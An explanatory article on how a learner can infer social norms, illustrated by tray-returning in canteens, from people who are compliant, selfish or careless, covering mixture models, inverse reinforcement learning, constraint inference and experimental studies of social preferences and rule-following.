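# Learning a norm from a mix of compliant, selfish and careless people: latent-type mixture models

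## Learning a norm from people who do not all follow it

Norm learning means working out a group's norms from how its members behave. A norm is a shared rule about what members should or should not do in given situations. Groups write down few of their norms, so a newcomer has to learn most of them by watching other people. Some of those people break a norm because they benefit from doing so, and others because they are careless. Latent-type mixture models are statistical models that account for these differences. They place each person, or each occasion, in a hidden category (such as compliant, selfish or careless) and estimate the norm and the categories together. The methods come from research on norms among artificial agents, work on inferring people's goals from their actions, and experimental economics.

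A newcomer to a canteen in a foreign country, who could be a person or a robot, sees a rack for used trays at the far end of the room and no sign about who should use it. One diner carries her tray to the rack, and the next leaves his on the table. Tan and Ong (2019) use this scene in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* to ask how people infer unstated rules. If the newcomer finds after several weeks that diners return 62% of trays when the rack is far away, it has to work out whether the other 38% are violations of a rule or whether there is no rule, and what it should do with its own tray.

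Researchers call each diner a demonstrator (a person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes) and each finished meal an episode (one observed occasion of choice).

### What diners do and what they should do

A return rate of 62% is a regularity in what diners do, whereas a norm concerns what they should do. Most people may do something that no norm requires, or fail to do something that a norm does require. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conceptual paper on what robots would need in order to follow norms, gives the example of putting milk in coffee. Many people do it, but nobody demands it of anybody else, so it is only a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of each other. In the encyclopedia article *Norms*, by Williams and Gibbs, Williams writes that a norm is "not a statistical average of actual behavior".

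A norm can also hold where hardly anyone visibly follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who, by one report, hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have seen few acts of sharing, but hunting alone for this reason makes little sense unless a norm of sharing was in force.

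The working definition of a norm in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* has two conditions: a sufficient number of people in the community follow the instruction, and they demand this of each other. It does not specify what number is sufficient, so it leaves open how rare compliance can get before the norm is gone. A tally of trays bears only on the first condition. There is some indirect evidence for the second, since carrying a tray across a room takes effort and benefits somebody else, and the paper treats both features as signs of a norm.

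People seem to reason about trays in roughly this way. Tan and Ong asked 200 American participants for their judgements about a tray scenario and a littering scenario. In the tray scenario, a diner, Bailey, leaves a tray behind, and an onlooker, Casey, either asks Bailey to return it or keeps quiet. Participants thought a tray-return norm less likely once Bailey had left the tray, and more likely again if Casey then objected. Tan and Ong compared participants' judgements in both scenarios with several models in which everyone present shares the norm but has their own desires. Those models' predictions correlated with the judgements at between 0.83 and 0.98. A simpler model with a norm but no desires correlated at only 0.38 for trays and 0.46 for littering.

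The evidence that the model needs a norm is weaker. A model with desires alone reached 0.94 for trays, as good as one of the full models, and was clearly worse only for littering, at 0.77. Many participants also assumed the norm existed before they saw anyone act, so the experiment is better evidence of how people lose confidence in a norm than of how they acquire one.

### Averages, majorities and outliers

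The simplest learner pools all the episodes and copies the average. In the canteen it would return 62% of its trays. No group of diners thinks this is right, because those who believe in returning trays think every tray should go back, and the others see no obligation to return any. A learner that fits one set of preferences to the pooled data does no better. It infers a mild preference for returning trays, which may not match that of any actual diner.

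At a 62% return rate, a learner that follows the majority always returns its tray. That is correct if the norm exists, but only by luck, because the same procedure gives the opposite answer wherever violations are common. Singapore's hawker centres, which are large public food halls, come close to being such a place. The National Environment Agency (NEA) had 1,402 residents surveyed by telephone in late 2020. According to NEA's *Vast Majority Surveyed Feel That Patrons Should Be Required To Clear Their Tables* (2021), 92% thought hawker-centre patrons should be required to clear their tables where there are facilities for returning trays. The average return rate at most centres was around 30%, so a robot that followed the majority would have left its tray on the table.

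The robot would also have learned different norms at different centres. Diners returned 60–75% of trays at centres such as Adam Road and 10–25% at others such as Tekka, and NEA noted that rates could differ widely even between centres of similar size, layout and clientele. NEA's *Cleaner Tables In Hawker Centres And Coffeeshops* (2024) reports that the average had risen to 65% by August 2021, before enforcement began. If the two averages are comparable, the robot would have learned the opposite norm within months, although nine in ten residents had said at the start that diners should clear up.

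The survey may not establish that a norm existed, because people can want a requirement without already holding one another to it. Some 76% of respondents also claimed to return their trays most of the time, but the observed rate was 30%, so some of them were presumably giving the answer that sounded proper. The Pride, a Singaporean website, cites a 2019 survey by Singapore Management University in which 36% were unsure whether returning trays was their job or the cleaners', and another 37% were certain that it was the cleaners'. There may have been a widely held norm that most people broke, or a norm that was still forming, and a learner that sees only the 30% cannot tell which.

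Another common repair is to discard outliers. This suits data in which a few odd observations spoil an otherwise good sample, but violators are often numerous. Suppose 62 of 100 diners return their trays, and the learner discards the ten least typical diners, all of whom left their trays. The return rate among the remaining 90 is 69%. To reach 100%, the learner would have to discard all 38 people who left their trays, and it could pick them out only if it already knew the norm. If only 30 of the 100 diners return their trays, the least typical diners are the ones who follow the norm. Discarding ten of them lowers the return rate to 20 in 90, or 22%, which takes the learner further from the norm.

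A high average doesn't prove there is a norm either. Return rates in Singapore have since settled at 94%, according to Zaobao's *强制归还餐具见成效 回收率达94%* (2026), but a diner there now risks a fine of 300 Singapore dollars for a second offence. The fine gives even people who don't care about the norm a reason to clear the table.

Designers of artificial agents have run into the same difficulties. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes a popular method in which an agent waits until somebody is sanctioned for violating a norm, then learns the norm from what that person did. An agent using this method learns little where people mostly comply. The paper instead proposes learning from compliant agents, but the basic version of this approach cannot easily handle occasional violations, so the paper extends it to do so.

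Current language models also rely heavily on sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated communities as newcomers. Each community had a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by, and a red X marked any agent that broke it. After 200 steps of interaction, the models had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did so in 55.3% of test episodes on layouts it had seen before. The main obstacle was finding out the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7% when the researchers told it what the norm was.

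The models' statements of the norm became more accurate mostly after their own violations, less so after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong belief even though other agents made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it. The canteen is harder in one respect because nobody there marks the violators. The other agents in Li and colleagues' communities also follow scripts, so the benchmark does not test learning from a mix of principled, selfish and careless people.

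### The same average from different crowds

The 62% looks different once the learner allows for more than one kind of diner. Suppose that 62.5% of diners are compliant and return their trays 98% of the time. The other 37.5% are selfish and, with the rack far away, return theirs 2% of the time. Then

0.625 × 0.98 + 0.375 × 0.02 = 0.62.

The newcomer gets the same tally as before, but nobody in this canteen returns trays at close to the average rate. Other mixes of diners also fit the tally. For example, if half are compliant, a quarter selfish and a quarter so careless that they return their trays half the time, the total is again 62%.

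These groups are latent types, unobserved categories that determine how a demonstrator chooses. Compliant people follow the norm even when breaking it would benefit them. Selfish people act in their own interest and give the norm no weight. Careless people choose inconsistently, whatever they value. What each type does also depends on the situation. In the canteen, distance to the rack matters, and a selfish diner sitting beside it may well use it. Surveys mentioned in NEA's (2021) announcement of a clean-tables campaign suggest that people are more likely to clear up where the racks are convenient and prominent.

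The newcomer cannot tell from an overall average which crowd they are watching, but following the same diners from meal to meal can help. If every diner returned their tray at random 62% of the time, fewer than one in a hundred would return ten in a row. In the canteen with only compliant and selfish diners, about half would. A learner that can identify the compliant group can learn the norm from that group alone and return every tray.

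### The concepts the models use

A *likelihood* is the probability of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. If the canteen has a return norm, a given diner carries a tray to the far rack with probability 62%. If it has none, the probability might be 5%, because a few people would walk there anyway. A *prior* is the probability the learner gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The newcomer might start out thinking a return norm is as likely as not. A *posterior* is the probability after seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. When the first diner returns her tray, the newcomer's posterior for the norm is 0.5 × 0.62 / (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 93%.

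Then the second diner leaves his tray behind. The probability of this is 38% if the norm exists and 95% if it doesn't, so the posterior probability of the norm falls to 83%. A newcomer who assumed that everybody complies 98% of the time would have gone from 95% to 29%. Allowing for people who break the norm prevents one abandoned tray from reversing the conclusion that the norm exists.

Bayesian learners of this sort can learn norms quickly. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a simulation in which a learner watched three experienced agents and learned most of their norms within 300 steps, including some that the agents followed only occasionally. It also learned norms that nobody held. Some of the candidate rules implied one another, and the approximation probably kept the learner from recognizing that one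 rule already explained the evidence for another. All three experienced agents held the norms, so the simulation included no selfish type.

A *mixture model* is a probability model in which each observation comes from one of several types. Each tray on the rack comes from a compliant, selfish or careless diner, and the learner cannot see which. The *type shares* are the proportions of the types in the population, such as the 62.5% compliant and 37.5% selfish diners above.

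The other concepts describe how a single diner chooses. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A selfish diner's might give the walk to the rack a small negative number and a clean table zero. *Temperature* is a number for how randomly an agent chooses among actions of different value. At a low temperature, the selfish diner leaves the tray nearly every time, and at a high one she chooses almost at random. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If a diner returns her tray day after day, the learner infers that returning it is worth the walk to her. But she may do this simply because she likes a tidy table, not because she is obeying a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* raises a similar objection, that IRL without further enrichment cannot distinguish actions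 that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community.

Researchers have combined mixture models with IRL, though to learn rewards in general and not norms. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) look for a set of reward functions that together explain demonstrations made with different, unlabelled intentions. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also infers the number of intentions. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) allows the active reward function to change from one demonstration to the next, and the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows it to change from step to step.

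In the canteen example, the modeller must similarly decide whether selfishness is a fixed trait of each diner or can vary from lunch to lunch. If each diner has one permanent type, someone who returns her tray except when she is late for a meeting is hard to classify. Fitting a set of reward functions also doesn't identify which of them, if any, expresses a norm.

### The steps of the task

Someone who wants to learn the canteen's norm with latent types has to do the following, roughly in this order.

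1. Give each type a rule of behaviour, so that the model yields a probability of returning the tray for every type and every distance to the rack.
2. Check the proposed types against those that experiments with people have found.
3. Decide how many diners to watch, and for how many meals each.
4. Where it is possible to list the candidate norms, update the probability of each one as the episodes come in.
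5. Otherwise, estimate the norm and the types together by expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between working out who probably belongs to which type and re-estimating the model on that basis.
6. Tell the careless diners from the selfish ones, since both leave trays behind.
7. Choose the number of types and decide which of them shows the norm.
8. Find out what happens to the learned norm when real diners fit none of the assumed types. The frail elderly people whom NEA exempts from enforcement leave their trays on the table too, and they are neither selfish nor careless.
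9. Work out which conclusions about the norm the fitted model can support.

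## Giving each type a rule of behaviour

The modeller defines each type by specifying how likely a demonstrator of that type is to take each action, in every situation and under every candidate norm. The model uses only these probabilities, so the label "selfish" adds no information. If two types have the same probabilities everywhere, the modeller can't tell them apart, however much data there is.

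### One formula for three types

A single choice rule can produce the probabilities for all three types:

P(action) ∝ exp[(own benefit − w × norm violation) / temperature]

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner calculates the right-hand side for each available action, then divides by the total to make the probabilities sum to one. Own benefit is what the diner gains or loses by the action, leaving the norm aside. Norm violation is 1 if the action breaks the candidate norm and 0 otherwise, and w is how much the diner minds breaking it. A compliant diner has a large w and a selfish diner has a w of zero. A careless diner has a high temperature, so benefit and the norm have little effect on what they do.

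Rules of this form are common in IRL. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that replaces temperature with a number β, which has the opposite effect. An agent acts at random when β is zero and always takes the best option when β is very high.

Suppose that returning a tray is worth +1 to a diner when the rack is by the exit, because it takes no effort and leaves the table clear, but −1 when the rack is at the far end of the room, because of the walk. Leaving the tray is worth 0. Compliant diners have a w of 3, so at the far rack they score −1 for returning and −3 for leaving, and returning is better by 2. For a selfish diner, leaving is better by 1. At a temperature of 0.1, both almost always take the better option. A careless diner, with a temperature of 100, returns about half of all trays because gaps this small hardly affect the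 choice.

People also sometimes fail to do what they chose, because they forget or the phone rings. Experimental economists call this a tremble. The rest of the canteen example uses the figures the rule gives when every diner does the opposite of what they chose one time in ten.

| Type | Share of diners | Chance of returning the tray, rack by the exit | Chance of returning the tray, rack far away |
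|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Selfish | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Careless | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shares are invented, and the next section compares them with what experiments have found. At the far rack, they give a return rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.62, which is the rate the newcomer saw. When the rack is by the exit, the rate is 0.86.

If the canteen had no norm, nothing would count as a violation, so compliant diners would choose as selfish ones do. The return rate would fall from 62% to 14% at the far rack, but it would still be 86% at the rack by the exit. A newcomer who only visited canteens with a rack by the exit could therefore watch for years without learning whether there was a norm.

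The rule also has one more parameter than observed choices can determine. Multiplying the benefits, w and the temperature by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so the modeller has to fix one of them. Many methods set the temperature to 1, which makes a demonstrator who chooses erratically look like one with weak preferences. This matters later, when the learner has to tell careless people from selfish ones.

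### Three ways to write the norm

The choice rule needs a definition of "norm violation". Researchers have defined it using sets of forbidden actions, penalties in the reward, and logical rules. Most work on forbidden actions and penalties concerns constraints in general, such as safety limits for robots, rather than norms.

A forbidden set lists what demonstrators may not do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known, simple reward and look for the constraints that best explain why demonstrators did not maximize it. They tried the method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people going around an obstacle. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. An expert takes the longer one. A learner given the reward function can infer that something rules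 out the shorter bridge, because crossing it would have earned more reward.

In this approach, a trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions) has a probability proportional to exp(β × reward) if it contains nothing forbidden, and zero otherwise. Forbidding something that no demonstrator did rules out other trajectories, which makes the observed ones more probable. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the observed trajectories. Unchecked, it could forbid everything that nobody happened to do, so the version that *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes includes a term that favours small sets of constraints.

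These methods assume that the demonstrators obey the constraints. If leaving a tray is forbidden and one diner leaves one, the true norm gets a likelihood of zero, however many trays other diners return. A mixture model avoids this because the forbidden set binds only the compliant type, so a selfish or careless diner can account for the abandoned tray. The compliant type still needs its trembles, because without them one forgotten tray would prove that a diner who had returned a hundred others was not compliant.

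A penalty, such as w in the choice rule, makes violations less likely but still possible. A forbidden set is the extreme case, in which w grows without limit. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, describe earlier work that adds such a penalty to a known reward. Their own method learns a soft constraint, which must hold only on average across trajectories. Their example is a limit of 3 units of energy. As a hard constraint, it applies to every trip, but as a soft one, it allows a trip that uses 4 units if another uses 2.

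Averaging works when demonstrators mostly comply and only occasionally lapse, but it seems poorly suited to a mixed crowd. A robot that fitted a soft constraint to all the diners together could satisfy that constraint by copying their average behaviour.

A penalty doesn't settle whether a diner is obeying a norm or pleasing herself. At the far rack, a compliant diner with a w of 3 prefers returning by 2, and so does one who has never heard of the norm but values the walk at +2. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and avoid it by assuming that the reward is known. A learner in the canteen can't assume this, and would have to estimate how much diners mind the walk from other evidence, such as how far they will go to fetch things for themselves.

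A logical rule, such as "if you have finished eating and there is a rack, return your tray", states when an action is a violation. Each episode either breaks the rule or does not, which gives the 1 or 0 that the formula needs. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* takes this approach and deals with norms specifically. Its learner incurs a large penalty for breaking a norm and complies with those whose probability passes a threshold. Unlike a list of particular forbidden places, a rule carries over to a canteen the newcomer has never entered.

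The learner in that simulation often inferred that norms did not exist when they were hard to satisfy. The same could happen in a canteen whose racks are usually full, because diners who want to comply have nowhere to put their trays. The modeller therefore has to write an exception into the rule or count the obstacle as a cost of complying.

### Why a diner left the tray

A diner who leaves nine out of ten trays at the far rack may not know the norm, may know it and not care, or may comply only when somebody is watching. The modeller needs a different likelihood for each case.

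A diner who doesn't know the norm can have as large a w as any compliant person, but the violation term is missing because she doesn't realise she is violating anything. She behaves like a selfish diner until she finds out, and like a compliant one afterwards. Suppose a diner leaves her tray on Monday, the canteen puts up a sign on Tuesday, and she returns her tray on Wednesday. If she didn't know the norm before reading the sign, the probability of this behaviour is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she already knew it and didn't care, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Her behaviour before the sign went up can't distinguish the two explanations, because she leaves her tray with probability 0.9 under both.

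*NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for embodied AI agents, shows how much this can matter. It gives agents a task and records whether they also respect an unspoken norm. The agents complied in 24.7% of trials without a hint and in 63.8% with a specific cue about the norm. With the cue, failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% to 12.5%, but agents more often traded the norm off against their goal. When the norm was to return shared objects, the benchmark's closest match to returning a tray, compliance rose from 0.0% to 50.0%, so ignorance was evidently a large part of the problem but not all of it. These proportions may not hold for people.

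A diner who complies only when watched has a w of zero. She returns trays to avoid other people's disapproval, so the modeller can take how much she dislikes disapproval, multiply it by the chance of being seen, and subtract the result from her benefit of leaving the tray. At the far rack she might return 90% of her trays in company and 10% when alone. To use this likelihood, the learner must record who else was present. If it doesn't, and she eats in company half the time, she returns half her trays and looks careless. A robot standing by the tables with a camera may also count as company, in which case it will see more compliance than usual.

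### One type for good, or a new one at each meal

How long a type lasts changes the calculation. If each diner has one permanent type, the learner multiplies the probabilities of that diner's choices within each type, then adds up the types:

P(choices) = sum over types of [share × product over episodes of P(choice | type)]

If each diner draws a new type at every meal, the learner adds up the types first and then multiplies:

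P(choices) = product over episodes of [sum over types of share × P(choice | type)]

The order makes a large difference. Take a diner who eats twice with the rack far away, and returns the first tray but not the second. With permanent types, the probability of this is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.106.

If each diner's type is drawn anew at each meal, the probability of returning the first tray but not the second is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. Counting both orders, about 47 diners in 100 would return exactly one of two trays, compared with about 21 if types were permanent. The overall return rate is 62% in both cases, and the two formulas are identical if the learner sees each diner only once.

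The formulas also lead to different conclusions about the diner herself. If types are permanent, she is compliant with probability 51%, selfish with 25% and careless with 24%. If she draws a new type at each meal, she has no lasting type to infer, but she was probably compliant at the first lunch (87%) and probably selfish at the second (71%).

Choosing the wrong formula can distort the type shares. Suppose diners draw a new type at each meal, but the learner assumes their types are permanent. Compliant and selfish diners return exactly one of two trays 18% of the time, and careless diners do so 50% of the time. If 47 in 100 diners return exactly one, the learner would have to class about nine in ten diners as careless to account for them. If types were permanent but the learner assumed a new draw at each meal, it would not use the information in how consistently each diner behaves.

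### Types that switch

Most people are probably somewhere in between, with habits that last for a while and then change. A Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, can represent this. The modeller specifies the probability of each type at the first meal and the probabilities of moving from each type to each other type by the next meal. Types are permanent if diners never move, and are drawn afresh at each meal if the probabilities of the next type don't depend on the current one. Suppose that between meals a diner keeps her type 80% of the time and otherwise draws one afresh from the population shares. The probability of one return followed by one failure is then 0.8 × 0.106 + 0.2 × 0.236, or 0.132.

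Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, applies such a chain to rewards. It calls the hidden types intentions and gives each a reward function of its own. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Guess a reward function for each intention, the starting probabilities, and a table of switching probabilities in which intentions usually persist.
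2. Turn each reward function into probabilities of action with a choice rule like the one above, in which an action's value includes the later rewards it leads to.
3. For each moment in a recording, combine the evidence from the choices before and after it to get the probability that each intention was active.
4. Re-estimate the switching probabilities from the expected number of moves between intentions.
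5. For each intention, draw a sample of the recorded steps, in which a step's chance of inclusion is the probability that this intention produced it. Fit a new reward function to the sample.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

Step 5 works because the choice rule can be inverted to get differences in value from probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the difference in value between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a diner returned nine trays for every one she left, returning a tray would be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than leaving it. The algorithm solves a set of linear equations to get the rewards from these differences. Because the algorithm can settle on a poor solution, the researchers ran it from ten random starting points and kept the best result.

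They tested it on simulated agents and on mice. Thirsty mice had explored a maze of 127 locations in the dark, with water at one of them. The best-supported model had two intentions, one that led mice to the water and one that led them back to the entrance, and mice were more likely to switch from the first to the second than the reverse. The method predicted held-out behaviour better than a rival in which rewards vary smoothly over time, and the researchers concluded that intentions change in steps. But in the simulation, their method also beat the rival when both had only one intention, so some of its advantage came from a better way of fitting rewards. Adding a second intention still improved their method much more than it improved the rival.

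In another experiment, mice had to work out which of two spouts currently gave water. The model found three intentions. In one, labelled "disengaged", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water but chose more or less at random after an error. This resembles carelessness, but the method has no separate temperature for each intention, so it represents this behaviour as another reward function. These experiments did not involve norms.

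In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) applied the method to a setting closer to norms, public goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. Contributions benefit everyone but cost the contributor. They first grouped the players by the shape of their contributions over time, then fitted a cooperative and a defecting intention within each group. About a fifth of the 2,938 players were "Switchers", who changed intention between rounds nearly half the time.

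Hausladen and colleagues interpret this as experimentation with strategies rather than noise. The switching rate alone cannot show whether they are right. With two intentions and a 50% chance of switching, this round's intention does not help predict the next one. A diner who switched in this way between being compliant and being selfish would return half her trays at the far rack, in no particular order, just as a careless diner does. An observer could tell them apart at the rack by the exit, where the switching diner would return 90% of her trays and the careless diner only half.

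Hierarchical inverse Q-learning gives the probability of a switch but doesn't explain why it happens. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets that probability depend on the situation. A reward function is locally consistent if it explains a demonstrator's choices along one stretch of a trajectory, even though no single reward function explains the whole. The paper's example is a driver taking the highway to lunch who changes route when a toll comes into effect. Without switching, the method reduces to an older one that assigns each whole trajectory to a single reward function.

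They compared the two methods on the routes of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination. The older method found two reward functions, but both amounted to driving directly to the destination. The switching method found one for the direct route and one for a detour along particular roads. Drivers on the detour tended to stay on it while traffic was slow and switch to the direct route once they could drive faster. Drivers on the direct route hardly ever switched, whatever their speed. The switching method also gave the recorded routes a higher probability, though 59 trips is a small sample.

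Some switches have causes that build up over time. A diner might put up with a full rack once or twice and stop bothering after a week of it. A Markov chain carries no record of the earlier full racks, so *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* replaces it with a small neural network that summarizes everything observed so far. The test was a simulated world where an agent became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The error in the value of the recovered "give up" behaviour was 5.60, modestly better than the 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning, with a spread of about 0.4 for each method across splits of the data.

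People can also change their behaviour without changing type. A diner might return her tray except when she is late for a meeting. If being late lowers the score for walking the tray back from −1 to −5, a compliant diner with a w of 3 will leave it, since leaving it scores −3. Her regard for the norm hasn't changed, and a learner that records how much of a hurry people are in can explain her behaviour without switching her to the selfish type.

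## Which types experiments with people have found

The canteen's mix of 60% compliant, 30% selfish and 10% careless diners is an illustration, but experimental economists have been fitting latent-type models to data from real people for more than twenty years. Their results give a modeller some idea of which types to assume and how common each is likely to be. Most of these experiments measure how people weigh their own money against someone else's, without giving them a norm to follow. A few directly test whether people follow a rule when doing so leaves them worse off.

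### Students dividing money

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) had 174 students in Zurich make 117 choices in February 2010 and the same 117 again in May. Each choice was between two ways of dividing money between the student and an anonymous participant. Helping the other person was nearly free in some choices and expensive in others. In 78 of the choices, students said what they would do if the other person had first made a kind or an unkind move.

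The model values a division at

(1 − weight) × own payoff + weight × other person's payoff

and converts values into probabilities with the same kind of choice rule as in the canteen. The weight can depend on whether the student is ahead of the other person or behind, and on how the other person has behaved. A purely selfish student has a weight of zero throughout. Bruhin and colleagues chose the number of types but left the weights open, so nothing in the model required a selfish type or an altruistic one. They settled on three types, because two or four gave less clear classifications and estimates that changed between sessions.

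Strong altruists made up 41% of the students in February and 36% in May. They would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when they were ahead, and 19 cents when they were behind. Moderate altruists, who made up 47% and then 54%, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining 12%, and later 10%, were "behindness averse". They gave up their own money to reduce the income of somebody who had more, and otherwise behaved selfishly.

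No purely selfish type appeared. Adding a fourth type only split the moderate altruists in two. The method would probably have found a selfish type if there had been one, since it found one in simulated data that contained it.

### Selfish people and the price of helping

Bruhin and colleagues discuss four earlier studies whose researchers defined the types in advance and classed between 44% and 54% of participants as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that the designs were poor at telling selfish people from moderate altruists. For example, someone who would pay 15 cents, but not 50, to give a stranger a dollar looks selfish in an experiment where helping always costs at least 50 cents.

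The canteen example has the same weakness. Suppose a diner minds breaking the norm only a little, with a w of 0.5. At the far rack, returning her tray scores −1 and leaving it scores −0.5, so she leaves it. She returns it at the rack by the exit, and a selfish diner does the same as her at both racks. A third rack, slightly out of the way, where returning a tray scores −0.3, would distinguish them, because she will usually return hers there and the selfish diner will not. A learner with no data from such a rack will assign both diners to the selfish type.

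A separate selfish group did appear in a wider population. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Participants chose one of seven divisions of money in each of 12 situations. In some they could pay to raise another person's payoff, and in others to lower it. The researchers grouped people whose 12 choices were similar, without assuming any formula for what they wanted. The same three groups, one of them selfish, emerged in all four sets of data.

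| Group | Same 467 people, 2017 | Same 467 people, 2020 | 348 others, 2017 | 916 others, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality averse | 48% | 45% | 54% | 46% |
| Altruistic | 42% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Predominantly selfish | 10% | 16% | 17% | 24% |

Inequality-averse people paid to help those who had less and to take money from those who had more. Altruists paid only to help. The third group, the "predominantly selfish", mostly took as much as they could for themselves. Some of them may still have helped others when it cost little, so the group may include people whom Bruhin and colleagues would have called moderate altruists.

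The largest group in this study, the inequality averse, didn't appear among the Zurich students. Students may be different from the people in the Swiss survey, but the choices also differed. The survey offered an equal split in each of its 12 situations, and the student experiment never did. Bruhin and colleagues cite an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller that shows how much the option of an equal split can matter. One person proposed a division of 20 units, and could offer to keep 17 and give away 3. When the alternative was 10 each, 71% chose it. When it was 9 for themselves and 11 for the other person, only 33% did. Presumably people recognize an equal split as fair more easily than a nearly equal one.

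### Inconsistent and confused people

The careless type also has some support. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 of their 174 students (8%) for choosing so inconsistently. As helping became steadily more expensive, these students switched back and forth between helping and not helping. The model could fit their choices only with a temperature so high that the choices carried no information about their preferences. The published shares of the other types exclude these students, so a modeller who borrows those shares should add them back in.

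The students who remained also differed in how consistently they chose. The model estimates a separate temperature for each type. The February estimates imply that if one option was better by the equivalent of 100 points, or one Swiss franc, a moderate altruist would choose it 96% of the time, a strong altruist 86% and a behindness-averse student 69%. A model that gives every type except the careless one the same low temperature would therefore be wrong about these students. The temperatures also fell between February and May, most clearly for the moderate altruists, perhaps because the students had had practice. When the researchers tested each set of parameters separately, only the temperatures changed significantly.

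Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, ran an experiment on planning rather than norms. Participants made a series of decisions under uncertainty in a difficult problem, first for practice and then for money. A Bayesian procedure inferred from the paid rounds how many decision rules people were using and what those rules were. It found three types, which the researchers labelled "Near Rational", "Fatalist" and "Confused".

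*Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem* found that people behaved similarly in the practice and paid rounds, so the types were not just an accident of a few choices. But the share of confused people probably depends on how hard the problem is. Returning a tray is easy, so a diner who does it erratically is more likely to be distracted than confused.

### Obeying a rule that helps nobody

An altruist may return her tray to spare the cleaners some work, without caring whether there is a rule. Experimenters have therefore invented rules that benefit nobody, to isolate respect for the rule itself. In an experiment by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, participants moved a figure past a series of traffic lights on a screen. The rule was to wait for green. Waiting cost participants money, and nobody enforced the rule. Typically, between 58% and 65% of participants in such experiments, including this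 one, have obeyed.

For *Why people follow rules* (2025), Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo ran four series of online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. In the baseline experiments, 55–70% obeyed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves. The researchers explain rule-following by intrinsic respect for rules, outside incentives, social expectations and concern for others. In the baseline, participants had no outside incentive to obey and obeying helped no one, so respect for rules and social expectations are the likely reasons people obeyed.

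In the canteen's choice rule, w represents respect for the norm, while a fine enters through the diner's own benefit. A modeller has to keep the two separate because incentives can raise compliance without changing anyone's type. Singapore's return rate under threat of a fine therefore can't be used as an estimate of the share of its diners who are the compliant type.

The baseline rates are not the shares of each type either, because different mixes of people can produce the same average, as with the newcomer's trays. Participants also knew the rule because the experimenter had told them, whereas some diners may not know it.

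### One norm and four motives

The canteen model assumes that diners share a norm but differ in how far they follow it. Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025), in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, tested a similar assumption in experiments with 575 participants. One player could take a bonus, which left a second player with no points, or forgo it so that the second player ended up with theirs. In one version, taking the bonus destroyed the second player's points, while in another, a lottery had already destroyed them and forgoing the bonus restored them.

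In the first experiment, 75 participants judged how appropriate each action was, and earned money for matching what most others would say. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated giving up the bonus 0.82 on average and taking it 0.26, with fairly little disagreement. In the second experiment, 70 other people chose whether to take the bonus themselves. They gave it up only 33% of the time on average, and individuals ranged from never to always. A learner that copied the majority would have concluded that taking the bonus was the norm.

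Lugrin and colleagues sorted people into four types. Unconditionally selfish participants never helped, and cost-sensitive ones stopped helping when it became expensive. Efficiency-sensitive participants chose whatever gave the two players the most points in total. Harm-sensitive participants prioritized avoiding harm to the other player.

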